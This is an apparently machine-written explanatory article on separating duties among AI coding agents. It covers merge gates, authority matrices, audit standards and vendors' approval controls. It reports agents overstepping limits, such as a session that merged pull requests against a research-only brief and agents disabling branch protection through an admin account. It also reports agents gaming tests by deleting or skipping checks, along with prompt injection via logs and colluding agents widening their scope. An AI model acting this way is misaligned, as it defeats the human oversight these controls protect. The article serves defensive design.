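# Separation of duties among AI agents in software pipelines

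## What separation of duties means and how an agent's change reaches production

Separation of duties is a rule that no party may complete a sensitive action alone. Companies have long applied it to money by having one employee create a purchase order and another approve it. In software, the sensitive action is usually a change to the code that customers depend on, and the rule requires that someone other than the party who made the change accept it.

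Until recently both parties were people. Software teams now give much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little or no step-by-step direction. A team may run many of them at once under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. One agent can then write a change, a second can review it and a third can merge it. This nominally separates duties, but whether it stops an unsafe change depends on the details of the pipeline.

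*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one such pipeline over twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing borrowers' financial documents. The three-person engineering team merged 786 changes. Manji links 657 of them to agents, some by explicit markers and the rest by inference. Manji directed most of those agents and wrote the paper, so it is good evidence of how this pipeline ran but does not reliably show how common its problems are.

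### From task to deployment

A change starts with a decision about what to do. At Bashi AI, this decision was set out in a written brief from either Manji (the technical lead) or an orchestrator. Each agent session (one running instance of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent) began with a brief.

The agent works on a branch, a named line of development that doesn't change the team's main copy of the code until someone merges the two. The agent saves each set of edits as a commit, a fixed snapshot of the files. Git, the version-control system most teams use, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so altered code always has a different identifier. For the most part, the agent decides which files to change, how to fix the problem and when to stop.

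When the work looks ready, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a branch. The hosting platform, such as GitHub, records reviews and test results on the pull request. The latest commit of the pull request is its head revision, the version that a merge would bring in. The head changes whenever anyone adds a commit, so careful teams tie every approval and test result to a particular revision to avoid applying it to code added later.

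The platform then runs automated tests. A protected branch accepts changes only when stated conditions hold, and a required check is a test run that must pass before a change can be merged into that branch. Bashi AI had one required check, which covered static analysis (inspection of the code without running it), the test suite and, from 7 October 2026, a trial run of database migrations. Another job tested row-level security, the rules about which user may read which rows of a database, but it ran only after the merge. A pass therefore meant only that the jobs somebody had earlier chosen for the check had passed.

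Review comes next, or at the same time. A person or an agent inspects the change and comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. Separation of duties is mainly about the decision to approve. The platform can compare account names but can't tell whether a reviewer thought about the change, so it requires a non-author approval, meaning an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request.

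The merge gate is the full set of conditions a pull request must meet before it can be merged. At Bashi AI, the gate on the main branch required one non-author approval and a pass on the required check. New commits cancelled existing approvals, and any unresolved review comment blocked the merge. Merging was a separate step from approval and involved deciding when and in what order to merge changes. It did not require a third account, so the account that opened a pull request could also merge it once another account had approved it.

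The team released a new version by merging changes into a second protected branch named production. Any push to that branch automatically deployed the new version to the systems that customers use, so the merge was the last chance to reject the release. The team made five releases in the twelve weeks, each with many changes that had already passed through main.

In one typical record from Manji's data, a pull request of 922 changed lines came from an engineer's account, with markers of agent involvement on its four commits. It passed the required check. A script then added a commit to bring the branch up to date with main, which created a new head revision. The new head received an approval and passed the check again, and the technical lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. GitHub recorded the author, the approving account, the approved revision, the test result and the time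 of the merge, but not who had decided to approve or merge.

Apart from any single change, a team must also decide who sets the conditions of the gate. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) call power over pipeline configuration, deployment policies and approval gates "control-plane authority", and distinguish it from "data-plane authority", which covers local work such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. No system in the research and public documentation they examined let an agent change the control plane without human approval. Practice was looser at Bashi AI, where agents worked through an administrator's account and at times switched branch protection off. Vendors' documentation describes how a product should work, and is a poor guide to which credentials a busy team will give its agents.

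### Where the rule comes from

Computer security borrowed separation of duties from commerce. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) traces it to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. The 1975 paper credits Roger Needham with the idea that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. A bank vault, for example, might open only with the keys of two employees. Once the vault is locked, different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). The same passage allows the holders to be distinct programs, organisations or people, so the original principle does not rule out software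 as a second party, as long as it is distinct from the first.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business processes. Their policy divides a process into steps and gives each step to a different person, so that one employee orders goods, another confirms delivery and another pays. They also suggested choosing the people at random, so that a conspiracy could succeed only by chance. Under their model, a person who certified a procedure for altering protected data could not also run it. Simon and Zurko point out that the model had no way to record the certifier's identity, so a security administrator had to remember this constraint and enforce it by hand.

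Role-based access control put separation of duties in a form that a computer could check. It attaches permissions to roles, and users get those permissions by holding the roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines two versions of separation of duties within this scheme.

The static version restricts which roles a user may hold at all. An administrator names a set of roles $rs$ and a number $n$ of at least 2, and no user may hold $n$ or more roles from the set. Formally, for every subset $t$ of $rs$,

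$$|t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \bigcap_{r \in t} \mathrm{assigned\_users}(r) = \varnothing$$

The rule means that no user can hold $n$ or more of the roles. With $n = 2$ and two roles, one for requesting spending and one for approving it, no user can hold both. With $n = 3$ and the four roles of a purchasing department, an employee can hold at most two. Senior roles that inherit a junior role's permissions also inherit its restrictions, because otherwise a promotion would let someone get around the rule.

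Dynamic separation of duties lets a user hold conflicting roles but not use them at the same time. In the standard's example, an employee can be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, and the supervisor signs off corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to be closed.

Neither version quite fits a pull request. Static separation would permanently divide a team into writers and reviewers. Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs. This objection may matter less for agents, since a team can easily start a session that only reviews. Simple dynamic separation is too weak because a pull request stays open when its author changes roles, so the author could write the code, switch to reviewing and approve it.

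Two further forms in Simon and Zurko's survey come closer, because they depend on what a user has already done to a particular object. Under object-based separation, no user may act on an object they have acted on before. A strict reading of this rule would stop an author from adding a second commit to fix a reviewer's complaint. History-based separation, which Simon and Zurko added themselves, permits repeated actions and only forbids one user from performing every action in a task on the same object. It can also require the actions to happen in order, such as creating a purchase before approving it. A rule that someone other than the author must approve the head revision is history-based, because it depends on the history of one pull request and requires the approval to come after the last edit. But if the task is defined as "write, approve and merge", an author can approve their own change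 and still comply by leaving the merge to a colleague. The rule works only if the task is defined as writing and approving alone.

### What audit criteria and supply-chain standards require

Many companies adopt such a rule because a customer or an auditor wants evidence of control. A SOC 2 audit uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to assess how a service company protects its customers' data. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, requires an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. According to Manji, the criterion does not prescribe review by two people, and Bashi AI chose non-author approval as the evidence it would offer. The company then had to be able to show, for any change, who approved it, whether the tests ran first and whether it reached production by a different route. Manji expects an auditor to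 treat approval after the fact, under a recorded emergency procedure, differently from no approval at all. No auditor had yet assessed the company's evidence.

*Source*, part of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification, sets a stricter requirement. It grades how much users can trust the way a piece of software's source code was produced. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history, and Level 3 continuous enforcement of whatever technical controls the organisation claims. Level 4 adds two-party review, which requires two or more trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. Manji cites this text as a working draft, although SLSA (2025) had already released the source track in version 1.2 of the specification.

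The agreement must cover the final revision, so edits made during review need review as well. It also applies only in its original context, so moving reviewed code to another branch generally requires another review. SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent's approval does not count towards Level 4. The standard accepts either a trusted person as uploader and a different one as reviewer, or two different trusted persons as reviewers. If an agent uploads a change under its own identity, the change therefore needs two human reviewers, one more than the gate at Bashi AI required.

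SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", automation that an organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts. Its examples are import bots and Dependabot, a tool that updates software dependencies. The organisation may let such a robot merge without two-party review, but only if no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent seems a poor fit for the spirit of that condition, because its behaviour depends on the text it reads as well as on its code, and outsiders can write some of that text.

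### What the rule should catch, and what it takes for granted

The accident, deception and breach of trust in the two-key passage each have a counterpart among agents. The counterpart of the accident is an honest error. On 1 October 2026, a merge script that agent sessions routinely ran at Bashi AI recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary status instead of the specific check. Branch protection would have been an independent barrier, but it was off during a security repair, so the one misreading was enough to let the changes merge.

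An attacker can deceive an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. An agent that repairs failed builds has to read logs and error messages, and Barnes and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft these to steer the repair. They do not report any such attack. A separate reviewer gives the team another chance to notice the manipulation, but a smaller one if the reviewer is an agent that reads the same log. Barnes and colleagues also say that reviewers may trust agent-written changes more than they should.

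A breach of trust would be an agent pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. In a mild case, an agent told to make a failing test pass deletes the test. In a serious case, an agent hides a change that widens its own permissions. Manji's records contain little evidence about such breaches. One session merged two pull requests although its brief told it to research and take no action, but the account does not establish why.

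In all of these cases, a second party helps only if whatever misled the first does not also mislead it. Ferraiolo and colleagues similarly describe giving separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, to make collusion less likely. Their model defines a user as a human being. They say the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" but leave them out for simplicity.

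The older literature distinguishes accounts from people. Saltzer and Schroeder attach permissions to a "principal", which they call the unit of accountability in a computer system and which several individuals may share. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the principals that belong to one user, so that the rule separates people and not just their logins. An early version of SLSA addressed the problem with strong authentication, which it defined as authentication that maps back to a specific person. If a login is hard to steal and its owner doesn't lend it out, two accounts are fairly good evidence of two people, who will usually make separate judgements.

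Merge gates assume that each account represents one person with independent judgement, and agents can make both parts of that assumption false. An agent can submit an approval through a person's account, as agents routinely did at Bashi AI. Two agents with their own accounts may run on the same model and miss the same fault. In both cases, the platform counts the approval because the author's and approver's account names differ.

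## How an authority matrix assigns decisions to agents

An authority matrix is a table of roles against actions. Each cell allows the action, denies it, allows it under a condition or passes the decision to a human. A merge gate controls who may accept a change, but a team that runs several agents also has to decide who may rewrite a task, alter the tests or deploy. The matrix can cover all of these decisions.

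The table lists roles rather than individual agents because an orchestrator may start an implementer for one task and shut it down an hour later, but the role's permissions stay the same. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for analysing who holds authority in agent systems, calls such a set of permissions an "authority signature". Many humans or agents can share a signature, provided that each contribution can be traced to whoever made it.

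Companies already draw similar charts for people. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) includes one, with 14 activities and 10 columns, that records who performs each activity, who is accountable for it, and who must be consulted or informed. A separate rule stops whoever writes a policy from auditing it within the same scope. Such a chart helps establish responsibility, but an authority matrix has to be precise enough for a program to use it to refuse an action.

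### The matrix as a function

Let $R$ be the set of roles, $A$ the set of actions and $S$ the set of possible states of the project. A state includes everything a decision might depend on, such as the files a pull request changes, its head revision, its approvals and its test results. The matrix is then a function

$$M : R \times A \times S \to \{\text{allow},\ \text{deny},\ \text{escalate}\} \cup \{\text{allow if } c : c \in C\}$$

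where $C$ is a set of tests that software can run on a state. When an agent requests an action, the platform looks up the answer for the current state $s$. If the answer is "allow if $c$", the platform has to run the test $c$ on the state $s'$ in which the action takes effect. The two states can differ, because someone may revoke an approval after an agent has seen it and before the agent deploys, a case that *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses to argue for checking authority at the last moment.

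An authority matrix must define a result for every combination of role, action and state. No team will think of all of them, so the matrix needs a default, and the safe default is to deny the action.

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a function for agents that negotiate sales. The function takes the conversation history, the current state, the proposed action and the constraints visible to the control software, and returns approve, revise, block or escalate. They tested language models as sellers against adversarial buyers, some of whom invented personal crises to push the price below the seller's minimum or tried to inject new instructions. With the function in place, the share of negotiations with an unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%, and the share that ended in a compliant deal rose from 12% to 96%.

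These results are probably a poor guide to code review. Software can compare an offer with a minimum price, and in the experiment it raised an $85 offer to the $90 minimum. It can just as easily check whether a changed file is on a list. But no such number shows whether a change is safe to merge, which is what an approver is supposed to judge.

### Keeping the author and the approver apart

Permissions for roles do not separate duties by themselves, since one account might hold two roles. The matrix therefore needs a constraint that applies to each change. Let $\mathrm{authors}(x)$ be the accounts that contributed commits to a change $x$, and let $\mathrm{ctrl}(a)$ be the parties who can make account $a$ act, either because they hold its credentials or because they direct an agent that does. An approval from account $p$ counts only if, for every $a$ in $\mathrm{authors}(x)$,

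$$p \ne a \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ctrl}(p) \cap \mathrm{ctrl}(a) = \varnothing$$

The second condition implies the first, because any account has the same controllers as itself. Stating both is still useful, because a platform can usually check only the first.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of the first condition to the reference documents that agents read. Whoever publishes a version of a document must be a different principal from its author. The programming interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty client can't skip it. By default, however, the rule is off, and the system approves new documents as soon as someone creates them. The system typically identifies a principal by an email address, so one person with two addresses could presumably satisfy the rule alone.

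The second condition matters because agents often borrow accounts, as Manji describes at Bashi AI. Both the owner and the agent sessions then control the borrowed account.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, offer a way to count the parties that a rule really requires. They define principals as independent holders of credentials, which need not correspond one-to-one to agents. For a protected action $x$, a policy lists the family $\mathcal{Q}_x$ of sets of principals whose joint signatures are sufficient. The "authority cut" is the size of the smallest such set:

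$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

An action's cut is the smallest number of principals an attacker would have to compromise to authorise the action on a false claim. The cut is one if any single signer is enough and two if the policy requires any two of three signers. Repeated signatures from the same principal count once. Sharing credentials removes the protection of having several signers, so four agents that use one engineer's login give no more protection than one.

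The calculation also assumes that an honest signer never endorses an unsupported false claim. This is a strong assumption for a code reviewer, who can miss a fault without being compromised, so the cut is better understood as an upper limit on the protection a second signature gives.

An authority matrix also does not predict what agents will attempt. Zhu and colleagues gave models false claims that, if true, would have justified a protected action such as a payment. Claude Sonnet 5 never proposed the action when too few signers were compromised to produce a valid authorisation. When enough signers were compromised, it proposed the action in 40% of cases under a one-signer policy and 33.3% under a policy that separated duties between two signers. Nemotron 3 Super proposed the action in 40–50% of cases under several conditions in which no valid authorisation for a false claim could exist.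 With a model like this, software outside the model has to block the action.

### A worked example

Suppose two engineers, Priya and Tom, maintain a billing application. Priya directs a planner, which writes issues (task descriptions on the hosting platform), and an implementer, which writes code. Tom directs a reviewer and a release agent, which merges and deploys code. Each issue sets a task scope, the files the implementer needs to change. The engineers also keep a list of restricted files, which covers the test configuration, the login code and database migrations.

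An invented matrix for this team might look like this:

| Action | Planner | Implementer | Reviewer | Release agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an issue | Allow if the scope has no restricted file; otherwise escalate | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Push to a work branch | Deny | Allow if every changed file is in scope | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Approve | Deny | Deny | Allow if no restricted file changed; otherwise escalate | Deny | Allow |
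| Merge | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow if the merge gate is met | Allow if the merge gate is met |
| Change test configuration | Deny | Escalate | Deny | Deny | Allow if a second human agrees |
| Change protection settings | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow if a second human agrees |
| Deploy | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow if no restricted file changed; otherwise escalate | Allow if the revision passed the merge gate |

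The constraint on authors and approvers applies to both humans and agents, in addition to the "approve" row. A push that edits the test configuration falls under two rows, so the team also needs a rule for conflicts between rows. In this matrix, the more specific row applies.

In the table, 22 of the 28 cells for agents are marked "deny". The implementer can't edit issues, because it could then widen the task scope to cover whatever it had already changed. The planner can't approve code, because it would be judging the code against its own understanding of the task and because Priya directs both agents.

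No agent can change protection settings, since an agent with that power could remove the other restrictions. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar limit built into a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves. An agent in that runtime can grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself.

An ordinary change might begin with a customer complaining that invoices show the month before the day. The planner writes an issue whose scope is the invoice template and its test, neither of which is restricted. The implementer edits both files and pushes them to a work branch, which the matrix allows because they are in scope. The reviewer then asks to approve the pull request. Its approval counts because it has no commits in the pull request and its controller, Tom, is different from the author's controller, Priya. The required check passes, and the release agent merges and deploys the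 change.

Neither engineer made a decision after the planner started work. Under the matrix, the reviewer was entitled to approve, but whether the dates are now right depends on the reviewer's judgement and the tests.

Suppose the new test fails on the platform's servers because they are in another time zone, and the implementer tries to add the test to a list of skipped tests in the test configuration. This change is risky, so the matrix returns "escalate". The decision goes to Tom because the constraint stops Priya from accepting a change by an agent she directs. Tom rejects the change, and the implementer fixes the time zone problem instead.

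If Tom had agreed, he would have received two more requests. The pull request would have contained a restricted file, so the reviewer would have had to ask him before approving it, and the release agent before deploying it. The team could let Tom's first answer cover all three decisions, but he would then be accepting a change before anyone had finished it.

The implementer can also make the test pass less visibly by deleting the line that checks the date, since the test file is in scope. This has nearly the same effect as skipping the test, but the matrix allows the push because it distinguishes the two actions by the files they touch. Only the reviewer could still catch the problem.

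Agents in different roles can also work together to get around the matrix. If the planner could put any file in scope, the implementer could ask it to add the login code and then edit that code, which neither may do alone. The condition on editing issues prevents this for restricted files. For all other files, the implementer is limited only by how strictly the planner sets the scope.

### Who accepts changes in published designs

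Published designs disagree most about who should fill the "approve" row. The simplest design assigns approval to a human and places few restrictions on the agent before that point. AWS's *Architecture* describes an experimental sample platform from Amazon's cloud business on which coding agents work unattended. Each agent has full permissions inside an isolated virtual machine, and a human reviews the result only when the agent opens a pull request, on the reasoning that any mistake should affect no more than one branch. This amounts to a matrix with one column for agents, and the document lists coordination between several agents as a gap.

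A proposal for the same project would add more columns. Planners could edit issues but not write code. Implementers could push code and open pull requests, but not approve or merge their own work or change security settings. Reviewers could approve and merge pull requests to which they had contributed no code. The proposal also grades actions by risk. An edit that follows existing patterns would need tests and one review, while a change to the test workflow would need an administrator and two approvers other than the author, at least one of them human. Bypassing the controls would also require two people.

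That proposal was pending approval, and it leaves two difficult questions open. One is how to enforce the roles when agents use an engineer's personal access token, which carries all of that engineer's permissions. The other is whether two agents under different principals could ever count as the two people.

Microsoft's *Define multi-agent responsibilities in the SDLC*, a training unit on the software development life cycle, sums up its rule as "agents propose; humans and policy accept". Agents open pull requests and produce test results, and then repository policy and human reviewers decide whether the changes merge. Applied to the worked matrix, this rule would change the reviewer agent's "approve" cell to a denial, so the agent could only supply comments and evidence. Similarly, GitHub's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, according to *Where Accountability Lives*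 (2026).

Microsoft also recommends dividing the work of writing code by file. An agent that updates dependencies may change only the files that list them, and a refactoring agent may change the source directory but not those files or the workflows. The main reason is that agents with overlapping responsibilities duplicate work and produce conflicting pull requests. Smaller scopes should also limit the damage from a bad change, but Microsoft reports no evaluation of this guidance.

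*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five "loops" used in MewDesign, a commercial AI design product. Each loop is an agent process that starts when the repository reaches a certain state, does one job, records the result and stops. The paper lists each loop's job and what the loop may not do. The planning loop can't approve its own plan or write code, and the building loop can't go beyond the approved plan. A third loop reviews the code. A fourth merges an approved revision into the test path and deploys it to a test environment, but has no authority over production. The fifth updates the records after a production release, but can't authorise a release.

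At MewDesign, humans must approve a specific version of the plan, then an exact commit for testing, and finally the merge and release to production. Permission for the test environment never extends to production. Agents also have no authority over database migrations, writes to production data or changes to payment logic.

The plan gate accepts only an exact approval phrase. In one case, somebody replied at 05:59 with the phrase and some additional text, which didn't count. This delayed the building loop by about two hours, until an exact reply arrived at 08:03. The strict rule prevents an agent from treating an encouraging comment as approval.

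Pang and colleagues audited 50 records that the loops left on 26 issues and pull requests over three days in July 2026. Five pull requests were locked for a test release. Three of them were released to the test environment, and two stopped before the merge. So the workflow could both run and stop under this division of authority. The audit can't show that the division prevented harm, because it had no comparison group and did not measure attempts to get around the rules. The system's main designer also carried out the audit.

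The paper acknowledges that the controls don't fully match the table. Some prohibitions exist only in the agents' instructions, and the automation writes to GitHub through an account that a human owns. A separate check of the configuration found one automation whose actual ownership did not match its declared responsibility, and the team kept it switched off until they had corrected this. Anyone who relies on a matrix has to compare it with the actual configuration, since a well-designed table can still describe permissions that the agents don't have.

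Pang and colleagues also warn against adding roles for their own sake. Giving two agents different names achieves little if they start on the same trigger, read the same information, hold the same authority and face the same checks.

### Authority that depends on an agent's record

All of these designs fix a role's authority in advance, whereas *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes that agents should earn it. It defines five levels of autonomy. At L0, the lowest, an agent can only suggest code. At L2 it can edit files without approval at each step and hand back its work, and at L3 it can run other agents that build on one another's work. At L4 it can merge and deploy within a policy that humans set.

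An agent would receive a level for one class of task once its measured record met a threshold. It would lose the level automatically if it fell short in later tests or in production, for example after a model upgrade. In the notation above, the level becomes part of the state $s$, so a cell can change from "escalate" to "allow" and back without anyone editing the table.

Khan and K S have built a component that observes agents, but not the one that would enforce the levels. They ran the observing component on 45 sessions from one developer who used one agent product. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1–35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items that agents marked as complete after editing, 136 (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim of completion, compared with a proposed target of at least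 95% for L3.

On these figures, the agents in the study would be far from L3, but the measurement has errors in both directions. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts some failed checks as proof. It also misses any testing the developer did by hand outside the agent.

More seriously, the levels do not require separation of duties. The evidence for L4 includes signed records of where each change came from and automatic demotion when performance drops, but not approval by a second party. An agent with a good record could apparently merge its own work. A good record is evidence of how an agent behaves in typical sessions, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when an attacker has planted instructions, which is when a second party would be most useful.

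### Dividing roles to improve performance

Some teams divide roles among agents because they expect better code. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) tested this with a manager, a researcher, an engineer and a reviewer. The manager orchestrates the work, and all communication between the other agents passes through it. The researcher studies the problem and writes a specification, the engineer changes the code and opens a pull request, and the reviewer approves it or asks for corrections. Each role has its own GitHub account, and a task is complete only when the reviewer approves.

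The Agyn team, working without human intervention, resolved 72.4% of SWE-bench 500, a set of 500 tasks from real GitHub issues in which a fix has to pass the repository's tests. Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple single agent, resolved 65.0% with GPT-5, one of the two models the Agyn team used. Benkovich and Valkov say they use the same system for everyday software development and did not tune it for the benchmark.

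Agyn's score is some evidence that a team of agents can do better than one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing roles. OpenHands, a general platform for coding agents, solved only three fewer tasks with GPT-5, scoring 71.8%. Agyn's engineer and reviewer agents ran on GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for code, and the two systems also had different tools and prompts. Benkovich and Valkov did not report a run without the reviewer, and they advise caution about small differences between scores.

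The paper reports no safety tests, such as planting malicious instructions in an issue, checking whether an agent would exceed its role, or measuring how many harmful changes the reviewer would reject. The benchmark could have provided some evidence. The team of agents failed 138 tasks, but the paper doesn't give the number of failed tasks in which the reviewer had approved the change. That number would show how often the only check in the process accepted a wrong change.

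Several choices that let the system work unattended would also weaken a safety control. The prompts discourage agents from asking for approval or confirmation, and if the manager stops without formally finishing, the system tells it to continue. When outdated infrastructure kept breaking the tests, Benkovich and Valkov told the agents to give less weight to failed checks that were clearly unrelated to the task. That is reasonable on a benchmark built from old repositories, but in a production pipeline it would let the agents judge which failures matter, with no instruction to ask a human when they are unsure.

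## Rules that stop an agent from approving or merging its own change

An authority matrix can forbid authors from approving their own changes, but the ban has no effect until software enforces it. GitHub's merge gate enforces it mainly by comparing accounts. For some agents, it can also check who assigned the work.

### How GitHub decides whose approval counts

GitHub never counts an author's own approval, but that doesn't require anyone else to approve the change. If an administrator sets a number of required approvals, GitHub blocks the merge until that many other accounts have approved. Another rule requires approval from a code owner, an account or team that a file in the repository lists as responsible for particular paths. A third requires approval from someone other than the last account to push commits.

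Let $a$ be the account that opened the pull request, $\ell$ the last account to push to it, and $P$ the set of accounts other than $a$ that have approved it. If the team requires $n$ approvals and turns on both further rules, GitHub allows the merge only when

$$|P| \ge n, \qquad P \setminus \{\ell\} \ne \varnothing, \qquad O_f \cap P \ne \varnothing \ \text{ for every changed file } f \text{ with owners } O_f$$

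Suppose Priya's implementer on the billing team opens a pull request from its own account, and Tom pushes a fix to the same branch and then approves the pull request. If the team has only set $n = 1$, Tom's approval counts, although nobody else has looked at his fix. The last-pusher rule would block his approval. But if the implementer then pushes a one-word correction, Tom is no longer the last to push, and he can approve the whole change, including his own fix. GitHub's rule is therefore weaker than the matrix in the previous section, which excluded everyone who had contributed a commit.

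The code-owner rule lets a team name only humans as owners of its login code, so agent approvals alone are never enough for a change there.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Sabry Farrag and Youssef Saber report that required approvals and both further rules are off until an administrator turns them on. They inferred this from GitHub's instructions for enabling the rules, because they found no GitHub page stating the default. Branch protection also exempts administrators by default, which matters to any team whose agents work through an administrator's account, as Bashi AI's agents did.

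An approval can satisfy all of these rules even if the reviewer gave the change little thought. Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It found more defects after release in components whose changes had little participation in review, including changes approved without discussion. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat the number of approvals as a measure of safety.

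### Why the person who assigned the task can't supply the approval

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, takes a task from a user, works on one branch and opens one pull request. The agent is the author of that pull request, so the ordinary ban on self-approval already applies to it. GitHub also gives the agent no power to approve or merge, so a human has to do both. Farrag and Saber found no setting that lifts this restriction.

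The ordinary ban on approving your own pull request would still leave a gap. An engineer could assign a task to Copilot and then approve the result, because the engineer's account didn't open the pull request. One person would then have both ordered the change and accepted it. GitHub therefore doesn't count that person's approval toward the required number, and its *Review output from Copilot* tells users that another reviewer must approve. GitHub says this preserves the controls that teams expect from required approvals and branch protection. Likewise, when an automation opens a pull request, GitHub attributes the pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

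This is a limited form of the matrix's condition that an approver and an author may not share a controller. GitHub can apply it here because it has a record of who assigned the task, and it also lists that person as co-author of the agent's commits. It has no such record when a team builds its own agent and gives it an account, so if Priya directs that agent, her approval of its changes counts. Giving each agent an account makes its actions easier to trace, but it also makes a person and their agent look like two separate parties.

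During the agent's public preview, GitHub said that the assigner would not be able to approve the pull request. Under its later guidance, the assigner can approve it, but the approval doesn't count. The effect on the merge gate is the same, but an auditor counting approvals by hand could now mistake the assigner's approval for a valid second opinion.

The exclusion also matters only where the team requires approvals. Otherwise, the person who assigned the task to Copilot can read its draft and merge it without anyone else checking the change.

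GitHub's agent merge feature complicates the ban on merging. According to a GitHub page that Farrag and Saber consulted on 10 September 2026, a user can have a Copilot session read a pull request, fix whatever is blocking it and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. The user authorises the merge before those fixes exist. If the team doesn't require approval after the last push, the merged version may be one no human has read.

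By default, GitHub also waits for a user with write access to click a button before it runs automated workflows on the cloud agent's pull requests. Administrators can remove this step, and Farrag and Saber point out that a user can click the button without reading the code.

### What four vendors require before a merge

Farrag and Saber compared the documentation for four coding agents: Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. They also collected GitHub's pages on its controls and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Their archive has 121 items, 107 of them distinct, as they stood on 16 August 2026.

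For each control, they asked whether a check is compulsory, meaning that the product does not proceed until the check is done, and whether a person performs it. They first used a single scale from enforced to advised to absent, but dropped it when they came to Cursor, where an agent performs a compulsory check.

A second coder, who did not see the first coder's answers, judged whether 13 mechanisms compel a check and agreed on 12 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement $p_e$ that two coders would reach by chance. Here the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.92 and the chance agreement works out at about 0.60, so

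$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.92 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.81$$

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.44 to 1.00, because there are so few mechanisms. The one disagreement concerned Copilot's ban on approving or merging its own work. The address recorded for GitHub's page returned an error, so the second coder could not find the quoted rule and coded against it. Farrag and Saber later found the page and confirmed the wording.

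The four tools take three different positions at the merge:

| Tool | Position at the merge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Compels a person to act, because the agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | A second person is necessary only if the team requires approvals |
| Claude Code | Compels a person to act before the agent merges a pull request that no human has approved | Applies only in auto mode |
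| Cursor | Lets an agent approve a pull request below a risk threshold | The team has to turn the feature on |
| Devin | Advises human review | Offers merging and automatic merging in its own interface |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. By default, it blocks the agent from approving its own pull request, merging a pull request that no human has approved, or disabling automated checks. The user can review a blocked action and retry it with manual approval. Farrag and Saber classify this as a human check because only a person can lift the block. However, a model decides when to block an action, and it could miss a case.

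Auto mode is the default in the terminal and VS Code for Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It is off by default in headless runs, which have no user at the keyboard, and for Enterprise and API-key sessions. A company that runs agents unattended in a pipeline probably falls into one of these groups, and would then have only Anthropic's advice to review changes before merging. Farrag and Saber's first round of coding missed the auto-mode rule, which a third coder found later. Eight of the study's findings were that a vendor documented nothing on some point. Readers who had not made the original claims refuted five of them, so the study's remaining negative findings deserve some caution.

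Cursor's PR Routing & Approval scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those that fall below a maximum the team has set. It withholds approval if one of Cursor's automated reviewers reports a problem that needs a human. If a pull request changes the approval policy itself, Cursor applies the policy from the base branch (the branch the change would enter) or requires human review, so an author can't loosen the policy and benefit from it in the same change. Neither safeguard depends on who wrote the code. Farrag and Saber reviewed 32 archived items of Cursor documentation and found no general requirement for a human to approve an agent's change before it merges. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating whatever the product suggests.

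Teams can also use Cursor's automations to give agents approval rights. Such an agent can approve a pull request, request changes or dismiss other reviews, so it could remove a human's objection.

Devin requires human approval only at deployment, when the code may already have merged. Its vendor, Cognition, makes the user explicitly approve every deployment through its hosting feature, which is off for enterprise organisations.

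Farrag and Saber list 15 compulsory mechanisms across the tools and GitHub itself, 13 of which a team can turn on, turn off or let someone bypass. They reviewed what vendors wrote and did not test whether the products behave that way, so a tool with no documented merge gate may still have one.

### When Copilot gives the approval

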